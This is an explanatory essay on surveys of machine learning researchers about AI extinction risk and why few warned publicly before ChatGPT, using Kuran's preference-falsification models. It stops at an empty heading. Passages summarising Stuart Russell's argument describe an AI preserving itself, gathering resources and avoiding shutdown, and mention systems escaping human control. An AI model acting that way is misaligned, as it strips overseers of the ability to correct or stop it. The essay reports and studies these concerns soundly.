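# Machine learning researchers' anonymous concern about extinction risk before ChatGPT, and their public silence

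## What the anonymous surveys asked and what researchers answered

In anonymous surveys in 2016, 2019 and 2022, machine learning researchers answered questions about how they expected advanced artificial intelligence to turn out for humanity. In both 2016 and 2022, the median respondent gave a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, with human extinction as the example on the form. Few researchers said anything like this publicly under their own names before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and warnings about AI became common in the news.

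There are three possible explanations for this gap. Many researchers may have worried but kept quiet because they could lose the respect of colleagues by speaking up. They may have had no settled opinion and given a number only because the form had a space for one. Or they may have meant the number sincerely but thought the danger too remote to be worth raising. Choosing among these explanations depends a good deal on details missing from the 5% headline figure, such as who could see the answers and how the question was worded.

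Public statements come only from people who choose to make them, so private polling was a sensible way to start. Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, wrote in its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) that it is hard to tell from voiced opinion alone whether the speakers are a "loud minority" or the visible tip of an "opinion iceberg".

### Who answered

The 2016 and 2022 surveys belong to a series that Grace leads, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which continued with rounds in 2023 and 2024. Grace's team wrote only to researchers who had recently published at leading machine learning venues, chiefly the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS, formerly NIPS) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). A paper at either is a mark of standing in the field, but the surveys reached doctoral students as well as professors,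 since both appear on author lists.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier, Dafoe and colleagues, 2017) describes the first round. The team emailed 1,634 researchers who had published at the 2015 conferences, and 352 of them (21%) answered between 3 May and 28 June 2016. The median respondent had spent six years in the field, and 82% worked in academia. The invitation left out the survey's content and goals so that people with strong views about AI risk would have no special reason to reply. The survey took about 12 minutes, and the team sent $250 to every tenth person who completed it.

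In the autumn of 2019, a different team with some of the same members surveyed a similar group of researchers. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports that the team contacted 2,652 authors from the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML conferences and got 524 replies (20%). The team kept 296 of these for its forecasting analysis; nearly all the others had skipped the forecasting questions. It also wrote again to all 352 respondents from 2016, and 84 replied. Across both samples, 373 people answered the question about the long-run effects of AI, so the 2019 result on extreme outcomes is based on more people than the 296 usually cited as the survey's sample.

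The third round closed less than four months before ChatGPT appeared. AI Impacts emailed about 4,271 authors from the 2021 conferences and received 738 responses, some of them partial, between 12 June and 3 August 2022, a response rate of 17% (*2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022). *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (Grace, 2023) adds that most invitations offered money ($50 in the final round) and described the topic in very broad terms, without mentioning AI risk. These measures reduce non-response bias, which arises when people who answer a survey differ in opinion from those who do not, but the views of the 83% who did not respond remain unknown.

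### Anonymous, or only confidential

People usually call these surveys anonymous. Strictly, a survey is anonymous only if nobody, including the organisers, can tell who gave which answer. In a confidential survey, the organisers can tell but promise not to reveal it. Fear of exposure is one of the three explanations for the silence, and a researcher who feared exposure would have cared whether the organisers could identify his answers.

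The 2016 survey team promised respondents confidentiality, which is weaker than anonymity. The consent page in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* includes the sentence "Your responses will be kept confidential" and does not contain the word "anonymous". Grace and colleagues knew who had replied, and they looked up respondents and a sample of non-respondents on academic websites, LinkedIn and Google Scholar to compare the two groups' citation counts and seniority. Answers could still be linked to individuals three years later, when Zhang and colleagues matched 49 people's new forecasts to the ones each had given in 2016.

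For their own 2019 sample, Zhang and colleagues regressed each person's forecast on that person's citation count, workplace and region of undergraduate study, which required linking answers to facts about individuals. The University of Pennsylvania's ethics board had granted the study an exemption. None of this is improper or unusual in survey research, but the survey was less anonymous than a secret ballot.

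The 2022 form has the most explicit terms. On the opening page, AI Impacts told participants that it would publish summary results and a dataset, with their responses anonymous in both. It also said that Katja Grace would control the data, that colleagues and contractors might have access, that the team could share data with public authorities if lawfully ordered to, and that the survey software would record location, IP address and timing. So the answers were anonymous to the public but only confidential within the team. As in 2016, the form ended by asking whether participants wanted to be recognized in print, and AI Impacts later thanked a long list of them by name without revealing their answers.

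Anonymity meant that reviewers, hiring committees, employers and journalists, who could penalise a researcher for a public warning, could not see a respondent's answers. Respondents still had to trust the few researchers running the survey, though most probably gave this no thought. In 2022 the opening page carried Grace's name and an AI Impacts email address, and anyone who recognised them could guess that the organisers took the risks of advanced AI seriously. If this influenced anyone, it could have led them to express more concern, to oblige the organisers, or less, out of irritation. The surveys give no way to tell which.

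### The question about the long run

Almost everything in the surveys depends on one defined term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The ESPAI definition sets a high bar, under which HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were to ignore tasks in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider whether machines could do the work, not whether anyone would adopt them. The aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 45 years in the 2016 survey, and within 37 years, by 2059, in the 2022 survey. On the whole, then, respondents were giving opinions about a world they expected to be decades away.

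Respondents to the long-run impact question first read the instruction "Assume for the purpose of this question that HLMI will at some point exist." They then say how positive or negative its overall impact on humanity will be "in the long run" by dividing 100% among five outcomes. These run from "extremely good", with rapid growth in human flourishing as the example, through a milder good outcome, a roughly neutral one and a milder bad one, to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

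The question asks respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point, so the 5% median is not a flat forecast that AI has a one in twenty chance of killing everybody. A researcher who writes 10% in the last box but thinks there is only an even chance that HLMI will ever exist is implying a 5% chance of disaster from HLMI. The correction is larger the more a respondent doubts that HLMI will ever arrive. The question also has no deadline, so an answer of 5% fits a catastrophe in 2050 as well as one in 2300.

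The question also introduces extinction with "e.g.", which makes it only an example of the worst outcome. Respondents might have counted a permanent worldwide tyranny too, and less strict ones might have counted a very bad century.

Müller and Bostrom asked a similar question in a poll they ran in 2012 and 2013 and reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They polled four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek association for AI, and the 100 most cited living authors in the field. Of 549 people, 170 answered (31%). The organisers defined HLMI more loosely, as a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and the worst of their five outcomes was "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". Respondents gave that outcome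 a mean probability of 18%, but the group means ranged from 6% among the Greek researchers and 8% among the most cited authors to 24% at the general-intelligence conferences, whose participants were already interested in the subject. Because these are means, the 18% is not comparable with a median of 5%. The closest comparison is between the most cited authors' mean of 8%, from only 29 replies, and the mean of 9% among conference authors in 2016. The covering letter promised anonymity, although each email outside the Greek group contained a unique link that showed the two organisers who had responded.

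In 2019 Zhang and colleagues kept the impact question nearly word for word but changed the definition of HLMI for newly contacted researchers. It now meant that machines could collectively do almost all economically relevant tasks (more than 90%) better than the median person paid to do them. This was a lower bar than the old definition, which covered every task and included cost. Researchers recontacted from 2016 saw the old definition. The two groups' overall impact ratings did not differ significantly, and the team pooled them.

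### What they answered about the worst outcome

The table gives the probability that respondents assigned to each outcome. Each row's median is calculated separately, so the medians in a column do not add up to 100%, although the means do, apart from rounding.

| Long-run impact of HLMI | Median 2016 | Median 2019 | Median 2022 | Mean 2016 | Mean 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% | 20% | 10% | 27% | 24% |
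| On balance good | 25% | 27% | 20% | 30% | 26% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 16% | 15% | 20% | 18% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 10% | 10% | 14% | 17% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 2% | 5% | 9% | 14% |

On average, respondents in every round expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to do more good than harm. In 2022 they gave the two good outcomes a combined probability of 50% and the two bad ones 31%. A researcher who answered like the average respondent could honestly call himself an optimist in public.

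The 2019 median of 2% stands out in the bottom row, where the figure was not always 5%. The mean for the same outcome that year was 7%, also lower than in 2016. The new definition may partly explain the drop, since people might reasonably fear a machine that beats humans at everything more than one that does most paid work better than the median worker. But the sample was different too, and no one can separate the two causes using the published medians.

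The median answer of around 5% also hides how widely researchers disagreed. In the 2022 AI Impacts survey, 48% of respondents gave the extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, and another 25% gave it zero. Only about 27% gave an answer in between.

Ten invented respondents make the arithmetic plain. Suppose they give the worst outcome the following probabilities, in percent:

0, 0, 1, 4, 5, 5, 10, 15, 20, 80

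The median of the ten answers is 5%, the midpoint of the fifth and sixth, and the mean is 14%. Four people gave at least 10%, including one who gave 80%, and two gave zero. If the person who said 80% had said 30%, the mean would fall to 9% but the median would stay at 5%. The median would also be 5% if all ten people had said exactly 5%, even though nobody in that group would be alarmed or dismiss the idea.

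Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the median probability that respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%, while the mean rose from 9% to 14%. Grace found that the share who put the probability at 50% or more rose from 3% to 9%. She also warned against the most common misreading of the median, which is that about 5% of researchers expect such an outcome. The high estimates matter more than the median for explaining researchers' public silence. It is much harder to explain why someone who puts the chance at 50% would keep publishing papers without mentioning it in public than why someone who puts it at 2% would say nothing.

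Some of the zeros for extinction may not have been deliberate. In the printout of the 2022 form, each of the five boxes already contains a 0, with a total underneath. If the live form looked the same, a respondent who filled in the other boxes until they came to 100% and left the last one alone would have recorded a zero for extinction without deciding on one. Some of the 25% who recorded a zero surely meant it, but there is no way to tell from the figures how many did not.

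In the 2016 write-up of the first result for AI Impacts, Grace wrote that it deserves special note when scientists guess that their own project has a 5% chance of an outcome near the level of human extinction. She cautioned that the figure could easily reflect a misuse of small probabilities.

### Asking about extinction outright

Because "extremely bad" was vague, the 2022 team added two questions that named extinction or disempowerment as the outcome. One asked for the probability that "future AI advances" would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The other asked about the same outcome from a narrower cause, "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". Neither question told respondents to assume HLMI or gave a date. Each went to a different random subset of respondents.

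The median answer was 5% to the general question and 10% to the narrower question about loss of control. These answers would be contradictory if the same people had given both, because extinction through loss of control is one kind of extinction from AI advances. But separate groups answered the two questions, so the medians need not conflict. AI Impacts suggested that the difference might be due to chance differences between the groups or to the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging a specific, vivid story more likely than the general category that contains it. Grace (2022) noted in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that the median was quite near the divide between 5% and 10%. In the long-run impact question, 48% of respondents gave 10% or more. If a few more in every hundred had done so, that median would also have been 10%, since people favour round numbers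 and few answers fall between the two. The apparent doubling may therefore come from a small difference between the two groups.

Grace used the new answers to check the old question, and guessed that much of the "extremely bad" probability referred to disasters on the level of extinction. That inference is fair, because if researchers had been using that category mainly for milder harms, the medians should have been clearly lower on the questions that named extinction, and they were not. But the new questions also included the vague term "disempowerment", which could mean anything from enslavement to comfortable irrelevance, as long as it was severe and permanent. A respondent could think it far likelier than extinction. The 5% and 10% are therefore probabilities of extinction or something comparably final, and no question in the 2022 round asked about extinction alone.

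Numbers like these can shift with the wording of the question, which survey researchers call a framing effect. The size of that shift is a separate matter from what respondents answered. The ESPAI data show strong framing effects in the forecasts of when HLMI will arrive.

### Whether society should do more about it

The team also asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with the present, defining it as work aimed primarily at minimising the risks of AI systems rather than improving their capabilities. In 2016 about 49% of respondents chose "more" or "much more", and in 2022 69% did. Almost all of the increase was in "much more", which rose from 14% to 33%, while "more" stayed at 35%. "About the same" fell from 38% to 20%, and only about one respondent in ten wanted less in either year.

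Wanting more safety research was a far more comfortable opinion to hold than believing there was a 10% chance of extinction, and the two should not be confused. The form's examples of safety research included work on long-term existential risks, but also interpretability (making it easier for humans to see why a model does what it does), formal verification, and policy research on how to spread the benefits of AI. A researcher who thought extinction talk was absurd could still want much more of nearly everything on that list.

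The surveys also asked respondents about a short argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He argues, roughly, that the goals we give a highly capable system may not match human values, which are hard to specify. Such a system will tend to preserve itself and gather resources in order to finish its task, and it may push whatever its objective leaves out to extremes. In 2016, according to a summary by AI Impacts, two thirds of respondents thought this was at least a moderately important problem, and a third thought it was at least as valuable to work on as other problems in AI. By 2022 those shares were 82% and 60%. In 2022, 58% called the problem very important or among the most important in the field, but only 27% thought working on it was more valuable today than working on other problems, while 40% thought it was less valuable.

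## What researchers said in public before ChatGPT

A public warning is a statement under the speaker's own name that AI could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. A call for more work on AI safety does not count, and neither does a published worry about unemployment or biased software. The speaker need not think the catastrophe is likely. Anyone who wrote 5% next to "extremely bad" on the survey form would have been expressing the same belief by saying in public that AI might cause human extinction.

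By this definition, researchers were very quiet before November 2022, though not silent. Thousands of people signed documents about the promise and dangers of AI, but only a few researchers warned of catastrophe in their own words. How silent researchers seem depends mostly on how far signing a document counts as speaking out.

### The open letter of 2015

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, released an open letter titled *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, which many of the best-known people in AI signed. The letter is short and mostly hopeful. The signers agreed that AI research was progressing steadily, that an end to disease and poverty was "not unfathomable", and that it was important to study "how to reap its benefits while avoiding potential pitfalls". They recommended more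 research on making AI systems robust and beneficial, so that they do what people want. The letter's strongest word for the risks is "pitfalls", and it does not mention extinction or catastrophe.

The list of signers grew quickly. On 11 January, the *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, put the number at over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers. Later that year, the magazine of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main American society, printed the letter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), with an editor's note that nearly 7,000 people had signed. The institute's counter has since reached 11,251.

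Most of these people were probably not machine learning researchers. According to the editor's note, the occupations they gave included computer scientist, journalist, filmmaker, economist, artist and health-care professional. Neither the magazine nor the institute gave a breakdown by occupation, so the number of machine learning researchers is unknown. The institute lists more than 80 prominent signers, most of whom worked in AI. They include Geoffrey Hinton (who left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about AI's dangers), Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who later shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks. The list also includes three founders of DeepMind and the survey organisers Katja Grace, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom.

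That list is so broad that signing the letter committed people to little, so a signature is poor evidence of what anyone feared. People with very different views signed it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, did, and so did Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, who argued in a magazine article the next year that experts did not see superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity. The second name on the letter is that of Thomas Dietterich, then president of the AAAI. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports his argument that a later survey in Grace's series, by asking researchers for the probability of extinction, promoted the idea that AI is an existential threat.

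Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) published a longer research agenda to accompany the letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, in the same magazine. Russell teaches at Berkeley and co-wrote the field's standard textbook. Daniel Dewey was a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Max Tegmark, a physicist, co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Their short-term priorities include the labour market, liability for self-driving cars, privacy and autonomous weapons. Their long-term priorities concern systems that surpass people at most cognitive tasks. They argue that the chance of building such systems need only be more than negligible to justify a modest investment in safety, just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance.

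The agenda also covers the danger in Russell's argument from the surveys, that a highly capable system will tend to preserve itself and gather resources. It adds that such a system would avoid being switched off or given a different task. But it uses mild language, such as "undesired consequences". It mentions a threat to humanity only in a quotation from Eric Horvitz, a research director at Microsoft who had written the founding paper for a long-running Stanford study of AI. Horvitz raised the possibility that superintelligent systems could escape human control and threaten humanity, and asked whether "such dystopic outcomes" were possible. Signing the letter was therefore several steps removed from making any statement about extinction.

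Even this drew some hostility. Russell and colleagues end by saying that people had called the agenda, and the concerns behind it, "anti-AI", and they reject that description. They do not name the critics or say how many there were.

### The Asilomar principles

In 2017 the Future of Life Institute gathered researchers in AI, economics, law and philosophy at Asilomar in California. The meeting produced the 23 *Asilomar AI Principles*, which the institute opened for signature. They go considerably further than its 2015 letter. Principle 20 states that advanced AI could be a "profound change in the history of life on Earth". Principle 21 states that the risks of AI, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", must receive planning and mitigation "commensurate with their expected impact". Principle 22 calls for strict controls on systems designed to improve or copy themselves rapidly.

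Principle 21 is the nearest thing to a public warning that a large number of AI researchers signed. Whether it amounts to a warning depends on how likely the signer thought extinction was, because it calls for effort in proportion to "expected impact", which means the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. A researcher who thought the probability of extinction was effectively zero could sign in good conscience, since the principle would then require no effort, though at 10% it would require an enormous programme of work. Still, somebody who found the idea ridiculous would probably not have wanted his name under the words "existential risks". A signature is therefore weak evidence of concern and better evidence that the signer thought the subject respectable enough to be associated with.

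Here, unlike with the 2015 letter, the institute counted researchers separately. At one point it reported 1,200 signers from AI and robotics and 2,342 others. A later tally has 1,797 and 3,923, which add up to the 5,720 now on the counter, so under a third of signers were AI or robotics researchers. The published figures do not separate machine learning from robotics, or show how many signers had ever published at NeurIPS or ICML.

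### Warnings in researchers' own words

Russell is the clearest case of a leading AI researcher who warned the public for years before ChatGPT. He defended the idea of an existential risk from AI in a 2016 magazine article, then wrote *Human Compatible*, a book about controlling superintelligent machines. *Book Review* (2020), a post on Slate Star Codex, whose author had followed the subject for years, describes the book as "crystallized proof that top scientists now think AI safety is worth writing books about". That one eminent scientist's book could count as proof suggests that few others had taken a similar public position by 2020.

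Others had spoken publicly earlier. In 2015 the writer Ramez Naam pointed out that Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates, whose fears about AI were widely reported, were not AI researchers, and asked what researchers thought. Scott Alexander replied in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, on his blog Slate Star Codex, with a list of researchers who had raised the issue, some of them leaders in the field. He complained that stories about AI risk always quoted the same few sceptics, such as Andrew Ng and LeCun. Viktoriya Krakovna, a doctoral student in statistics at Harvard and a founder of the Future of Life Institute, brought the list to the institute's readers in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* (2015).

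Alexander listed only the most prestigious people: full professors at good universities with many highly cited papers, or very well-respected scientists at big companies. He wanted to show that serious researchers took the risk seriously, so his list cannot be used to estimate how common such views were. Nobody was compiling the opinions of ordinary conference authors, and reporters had little reason to call them. A doctoral student who said at a poster session that AI might cause extinction left no record, so some of the apparent silence exists only because nobody wrote down what researchers said.

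Researchers' scepticism is well documented. The Stanford study's founding paper had raised the question of threats to humanity. In the study's later report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, the panel wrote that, unlike in the movies, no race of superhuman robots was in prospect. IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* answers this and similar claims, and expresses surprise that AI researchers themselves were now calling such machines impossible. An earlier panel, which the AAAI convened in 2008 and 2009, had reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a rapid and sustained process in which machines improve themselves, but its members shared a sense that more research on understanding and verifying complex systems would be valuable.

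In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Roman Yampolskiy (2021), a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, classified the kinds of scepticism about AI risk, compared them with other kinds of scientific scepticism, and proposed ways to reduce such scepticism "at least amongst artificial intelligence researchers". He would have had little reason to write the paper if he thought most researchers in the field privately agreed with him. He could have been wrong about their private views, since he, like everyone else, was judging from what people said.

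### Etzioni's poll and the reply

The most direct public argument over what AI researchers believed took place in *MIT Technology Review* in autumn 2016. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had argued that a machine much cleverer than people could be disastrous, and it cited surveys of AI researchers on when such machines might arrive. Etzioni thought the press was exaggerating the danger and ran his own poll.

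AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019) reports that in March 2016 the AAAI sent an anonymous survey on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its fellows, members honoured for significant contributions to AI, usually over at least ten years. The survey quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field" and asked one question: "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty fellows answered, a response rate of 41%.

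| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the result on 20 September. He treated anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and so counted 92.5% of the fellows as agreeing with him. The subtitle said that few of "the people who should really know" believed AI was a threat to humanity. The original headline flatly denied that experts saw superintelligent AI as a threat. By November 2019, a softer headline said that most experts thought the threat was smaller than readers might suppose.

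Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, replied together with Russell in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Their main objection is that Etzioni asked the fellows when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it threatened humanity, and inferred their views on the threat from the dates they gave. That inference works only if a danger more than 25 years away is no danger, and by that logic, they argue, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. They point out that 75% of the fellows thought superintelligence would come eventually, so Etzioni could have used the same data for a headline about its inevitability.

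Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" in the poll. Bostrom thought the median forecasts in his surveys gave too little probability to late dates. On Etzioni's reading, both men would therefore have counted as unworried, though they were two of the best-known people warning about the risk.

Dafoe and Russell also cited Müller and Bostrom's poll, in which more than half of the most cited authors who replied gave at least a 15% chance to an outcome that was "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". This is a better question than Etzioni's, but there were only 29 replies, so "more than half" could be as few as 15 people. The figure also combines catastrophe with a future that is merely worse than the present.

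The rest of the reply answers the familiar complaint that pessimists forget the good AI could do. Dafoe and Russell compare this to faulting nuclear engineers who study meltdowns for neglecting the benefits of cheap electricity. They recall that in September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting energy from atoms as "moonshine", and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours later. They also list eminent people who had pointed to the risks of AI: Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener, I.J. Good and Marvin Minsky, all of whom had died by the time the reply appeared. Although the reply was meant to show that experts were worried, the only living AI researchers it names as having recognised the problem are Russell and Etzioni, whom they were answering.

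The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, announced the reply as the work of its research associate Dafoe, so Dafoe had a tie to the man he and his co-author were defending. In their fuller analysis, they found Etzioni's results similar to those of Müller and Bostrom. That seems plausible, since a researcher can expect superintelligence in fifty years and still think there is a 5% chance that it ends badly.

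Etzioni responded graciously on 2 November. He apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, having already apologised to Bostrom by email. He agreed with his critics that scientists should use data to assess claims about AI risk and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He did not concede the argument about his poll, and he left the remaining differences for time to settle.

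The anonymous fellow's remark shows that anonymity could bring out contempt for a person raising fears, as well as hidden fears. One remark cannot establish how common the attitude was, but a younger researcher who read the article would have learned that at least one of the field's honoured members talked this way, and that a leading figure had chosen to print it.

### Speaking out about weapons

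AI researchers' response to autonomous weapons suggests that they did not simply dislike public controversy. These weapons select and attack targets without a person directing each strike. In August 2017, as Morris (2017) reported in *Fortune*, 116 roboticists and AI researchers signed a letter to the United Nations urging strict oversight of them. The signers described the dangers in dire terms and called the need for action urgent. An accompanying press release went further and said that the group wanted an international ban.

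People in AI were thus willing to sign an alarming statement to governments about AI on a matter of life and death, so general shyness cannot explain why so few did the same about extinction. The comparison is limited, though, because the signers whom Morris mentions, including Musk and DeepMind's Mustafa Suleyman, were company founders and executives, who had less to fear from reviewers and hiring committees than a doctoral student did. Also, a researcher who opposes killer robots can continue their own work unchanged, while one who says that the field's central ambition might kill everyone invites the question of why they are still pursuing it.

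The Asilomar principles allow a cleaner comparison, because the same people signed the statements on weapons and on existential risk. They agreed in Principle 18 that an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons "should be avoided", but in Principle 21 they called only for effort in proportion to the expected impact of existential risks. They may have been cautious about a touchy subject or may have disagreed about how large the risk was, and the wording fits either explanation.

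### How rare warnings were

Nobody seems to have counted the conference authors who gave public warnings before ChatGPT. A rough estimate is still possible, as long as its assumptions are in plain view:

1. The conference authors are the roughly 4,271 people whom AI Impacts invited to its 2022 survey. The number who published at NeurIPS or ICML at some point between 2014 and 2022 is larger, so this assumption makes warnings look more common than they were.
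2. Fifty of them gave a warning in their own words. This is a guess, and probably a generous one, given how few names appear even in articles by people who were looking for them.
3. All fifty belonged to the worried group. If some thought the risk tiny and mentioned it anyway, even fewer of the worried spoke.
4. The people who ignored the survey, 83% of those invited, were either all unworried or just like the people who answered. The truth presumably lies somewhere between these extremes.

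In the 2022 survey, 9% of respondents gave the extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 50%, and 48% gave it at least 10%. With 738 responses, the assumptions produce these figures:

| Probability given to "extremely bad" | Worried researchers, if no non-respondent was worried | Share who warned | Worried researchers, if non-respondents were like respondents | Share who warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
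| At least 50% | 66 | 76% | 384 | 13% |
| At least 10% | 354 | 14% | 2,050 | 2% |

The counts of 66 and 354 are slightly too high, because some of the 738 respondents left questions blank. Among the most alarmed researchers, perhaps three quarters had spoken publicly, or perhaps only one in eight. Most of the larger group, who saw at least a 10% chance of disaster, had stayed silent in either case. Even if we double the guess to a hundred warnings, about 70% of them would have been silent in the most favourable case and 95% in the other.

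The result changes a great deal if signatures count as public statements. If one in five of the 1,797 AI and robotics researchers who signed the Asilomar principles was a conference author, that would be about 360 people, close to the 384 who might have put the chance of disaster at 50% or more. There is no evidence for or against that proportion. Even if principle 21 is accepted as a warning, this is a weak argument that the most worried researchers had in effect spoken. Nothing shows that they were the people who signed, and signing a list of 23 principles is a very soft way to say that one's field has an even chance of ending in catastrophe.

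Many researchers may have feared disaster and said nothing, but the surveys and the public record together do not identify any of them. Settling the question would require records that link each person's survey answers to their public statements, and no public dataset appears to do this. The published survey data is anonymous, which protects respondents but also prevents such matching, so only totals can be compared. A future survey could ask respondents whether they had ever voiced their concern in public, which would be much simpler than tracing names.

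Russell is the exception, because he revealed his answer to Etzioni's anonymous poll. He had chosen "more than 25 years", the most common answer, which Etzioni had taken as a sign that experts saw no threat.

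## The case that concern was suppressed

Russell risked little by revealing his answer, since he was an eminent professor who had already warned about AI in public. A doctoral student with the same fear had more to lose, and she could not tell how many people at her conference shared it. The suppression view holds that much of the field was in her position, and that researchers gave their real opinion only on a confidential form because they expected to be penalized for speaking publicly or thought they were nearly alone.

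This view rests on a theory that the economist Timur Kuran developed to explain why revolutions surprise almost everyone. He set it out at length in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). He calls the central act preference falsification and defines it, in a passage that Econlib reprints, as "the selection of a public preference that differs from one's private preference". The private preference is what the person would express without social pressure.

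The researchers fit this definition imperfectly. Their survey answers about extinction were beliefs about what will happen, not preferences, though Kuran also writes of "knowledge falsification", in which people misrepresent what they know under pressure. Most of the researchers also kept quiet rather than claiming to be unworried. But when well-known figures in a field dismiss a danger, colleagues are likely to take silence for agreement. That is enough for Kuran's argument, which depends on how large each camp appears.

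### What a person gains and loses by speaking

In his *Review of Timur Kuran, Private Truths, Public Lies* (1996), the economist Eric Rasmusen explains that, in Kuran's account, people weigh three things when deciding what to say: intrinsic utility, the benefit of getting the outcome they want; expressive utility, the satisfaction of being true to themselves; and reputational utility, which depends on how others respond to what they say. Someone whose honest position is 30 on a scale of 100, but whose reputation would be best served by 70, will usually declare something in between.

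An earlier model by Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, is simpler and easier to apply. It has a government and an opposition, and each person chooses which to support in public. If x is the position he would take in a secret ballot and y is the one he takes in public, he chooses y to make this sum as large as possible:

R(y) + N(y | x)

R is reputational utility and N is the value of integrity, which shrinks as y moves away from x. Kuran leaves out the outcome because one person's voice has almost no effect on who governs, so the prospect of a better government gives nobody a reason to speak up. R depends on the size of the movement, because members give one another company, support and a sense of importance, and a larger movement offers more of each.

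Some invented numbers show how this works for researchers. Suppose that silence earns a researcher one point for every 1% of colleagues who are silent, a public warning earns one point for every 1% who warn, and complete honesty earns 50 points. In a silent field, the most worried researcher gets 100 points for silence and 50 for a warning, so she says nothing. When a quarter of her colleagues are warning, she gets 75 points either way, and one more warning would lead her to speak. A researcher who is only half convinced is equally honest whether he speaks or not, so he waits until half the field has spoken. If honesty were worth 120 points to the most worried researcher, she would speak even if nobody else did.

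Kuran's sum leaves out a speaker's chance of changing the outcome. That makes sense for a doctoral student, whose warning would change nothing, but less sense for the field's leaders. Rasmusen objects that people in small groups often do expect to influence a decision, and Kuran gives a lieutenant in the capital more weight than a peasant in a remote region. A few thousand conference authors are a small group, and a warning from Hinton or Bengio in 2016 would have been news. If either had privately feared catastrophe, the chance of preventing it would have been a reason to speak.

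### Ten worried researchers

A person's threshold is the point at which they switch from silence to speech. Granovetter (1978) had used the idea to describe riots, defining a threshold as the proportion of the group a person must see join before joining too. He called people with a threshold of zero, who will riot even if nobody else does, "instigators". Living Economics' *Private Truths and Public Lies* uses numbers of people instead of proportions, which is easier in a small group. Its "threshold sequence" lists people in order of how many fellow dissidents each must see before speaking.

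Take ten researchers who are all privately worried, and who have these thresholds:

1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9

Nobody speaks, because even the two researchers with the lowest threshold, 1, are each waiting for one other person to speak first. If one of those thresholds falls to 0, perhaps because that researcher has retired and no longer cares what reviewers think, she speaks. The other researcher with a threshold of 1 then speaks, followed by the one whose threshold is 2, and so on until all ten have given a public warning. Nine of them are exactly as worried as they were before, and the first to speak may be no more worried either.

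The first group's opinions are compatible with everyone speaking as well as with everyone staying silent. If all ten had spoken yesterday, each would have seen nine others speak. Nobody's threshold is above nine, so nobody would have a reason to stop today.

Small changes elsewhere in the list also matter:

| Thresholds of the ten | Average threshold | How many speak |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.6 | 0 |
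| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.5 | 10 |
| 0, 1, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.6 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 0 |

In the third group, two people speak and then the speaking stops, because nobody has a threshold of 2. The members of the last group are by far the most willing to speak, but none of them does. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) make the same point about groups of 100, where a cascade can mobilise everyone in one group while another group with a much higher average interest in taking part does not mobilise. The silence of machine learning researchers before 2022 is therefore poor evidence of how worried the average researcher was.

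Private concern can also grow a good deal without any public sign of it. In one of Kuran's cases, a fifth of the population becomes privately opposed to the government in the most extreme degree, yet everyone still supports it publicly because nobody would benefit from going first. Similarly, the share of survey respondents who put the chance of disaster at 50% or more tripled between 2016 and 2022, while public warnings remained rare. Kuran's theory predicts this pattern, but it would also appear if the newly worried researchers simply saw no reason to speak publicly.

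### Thinking one is alone

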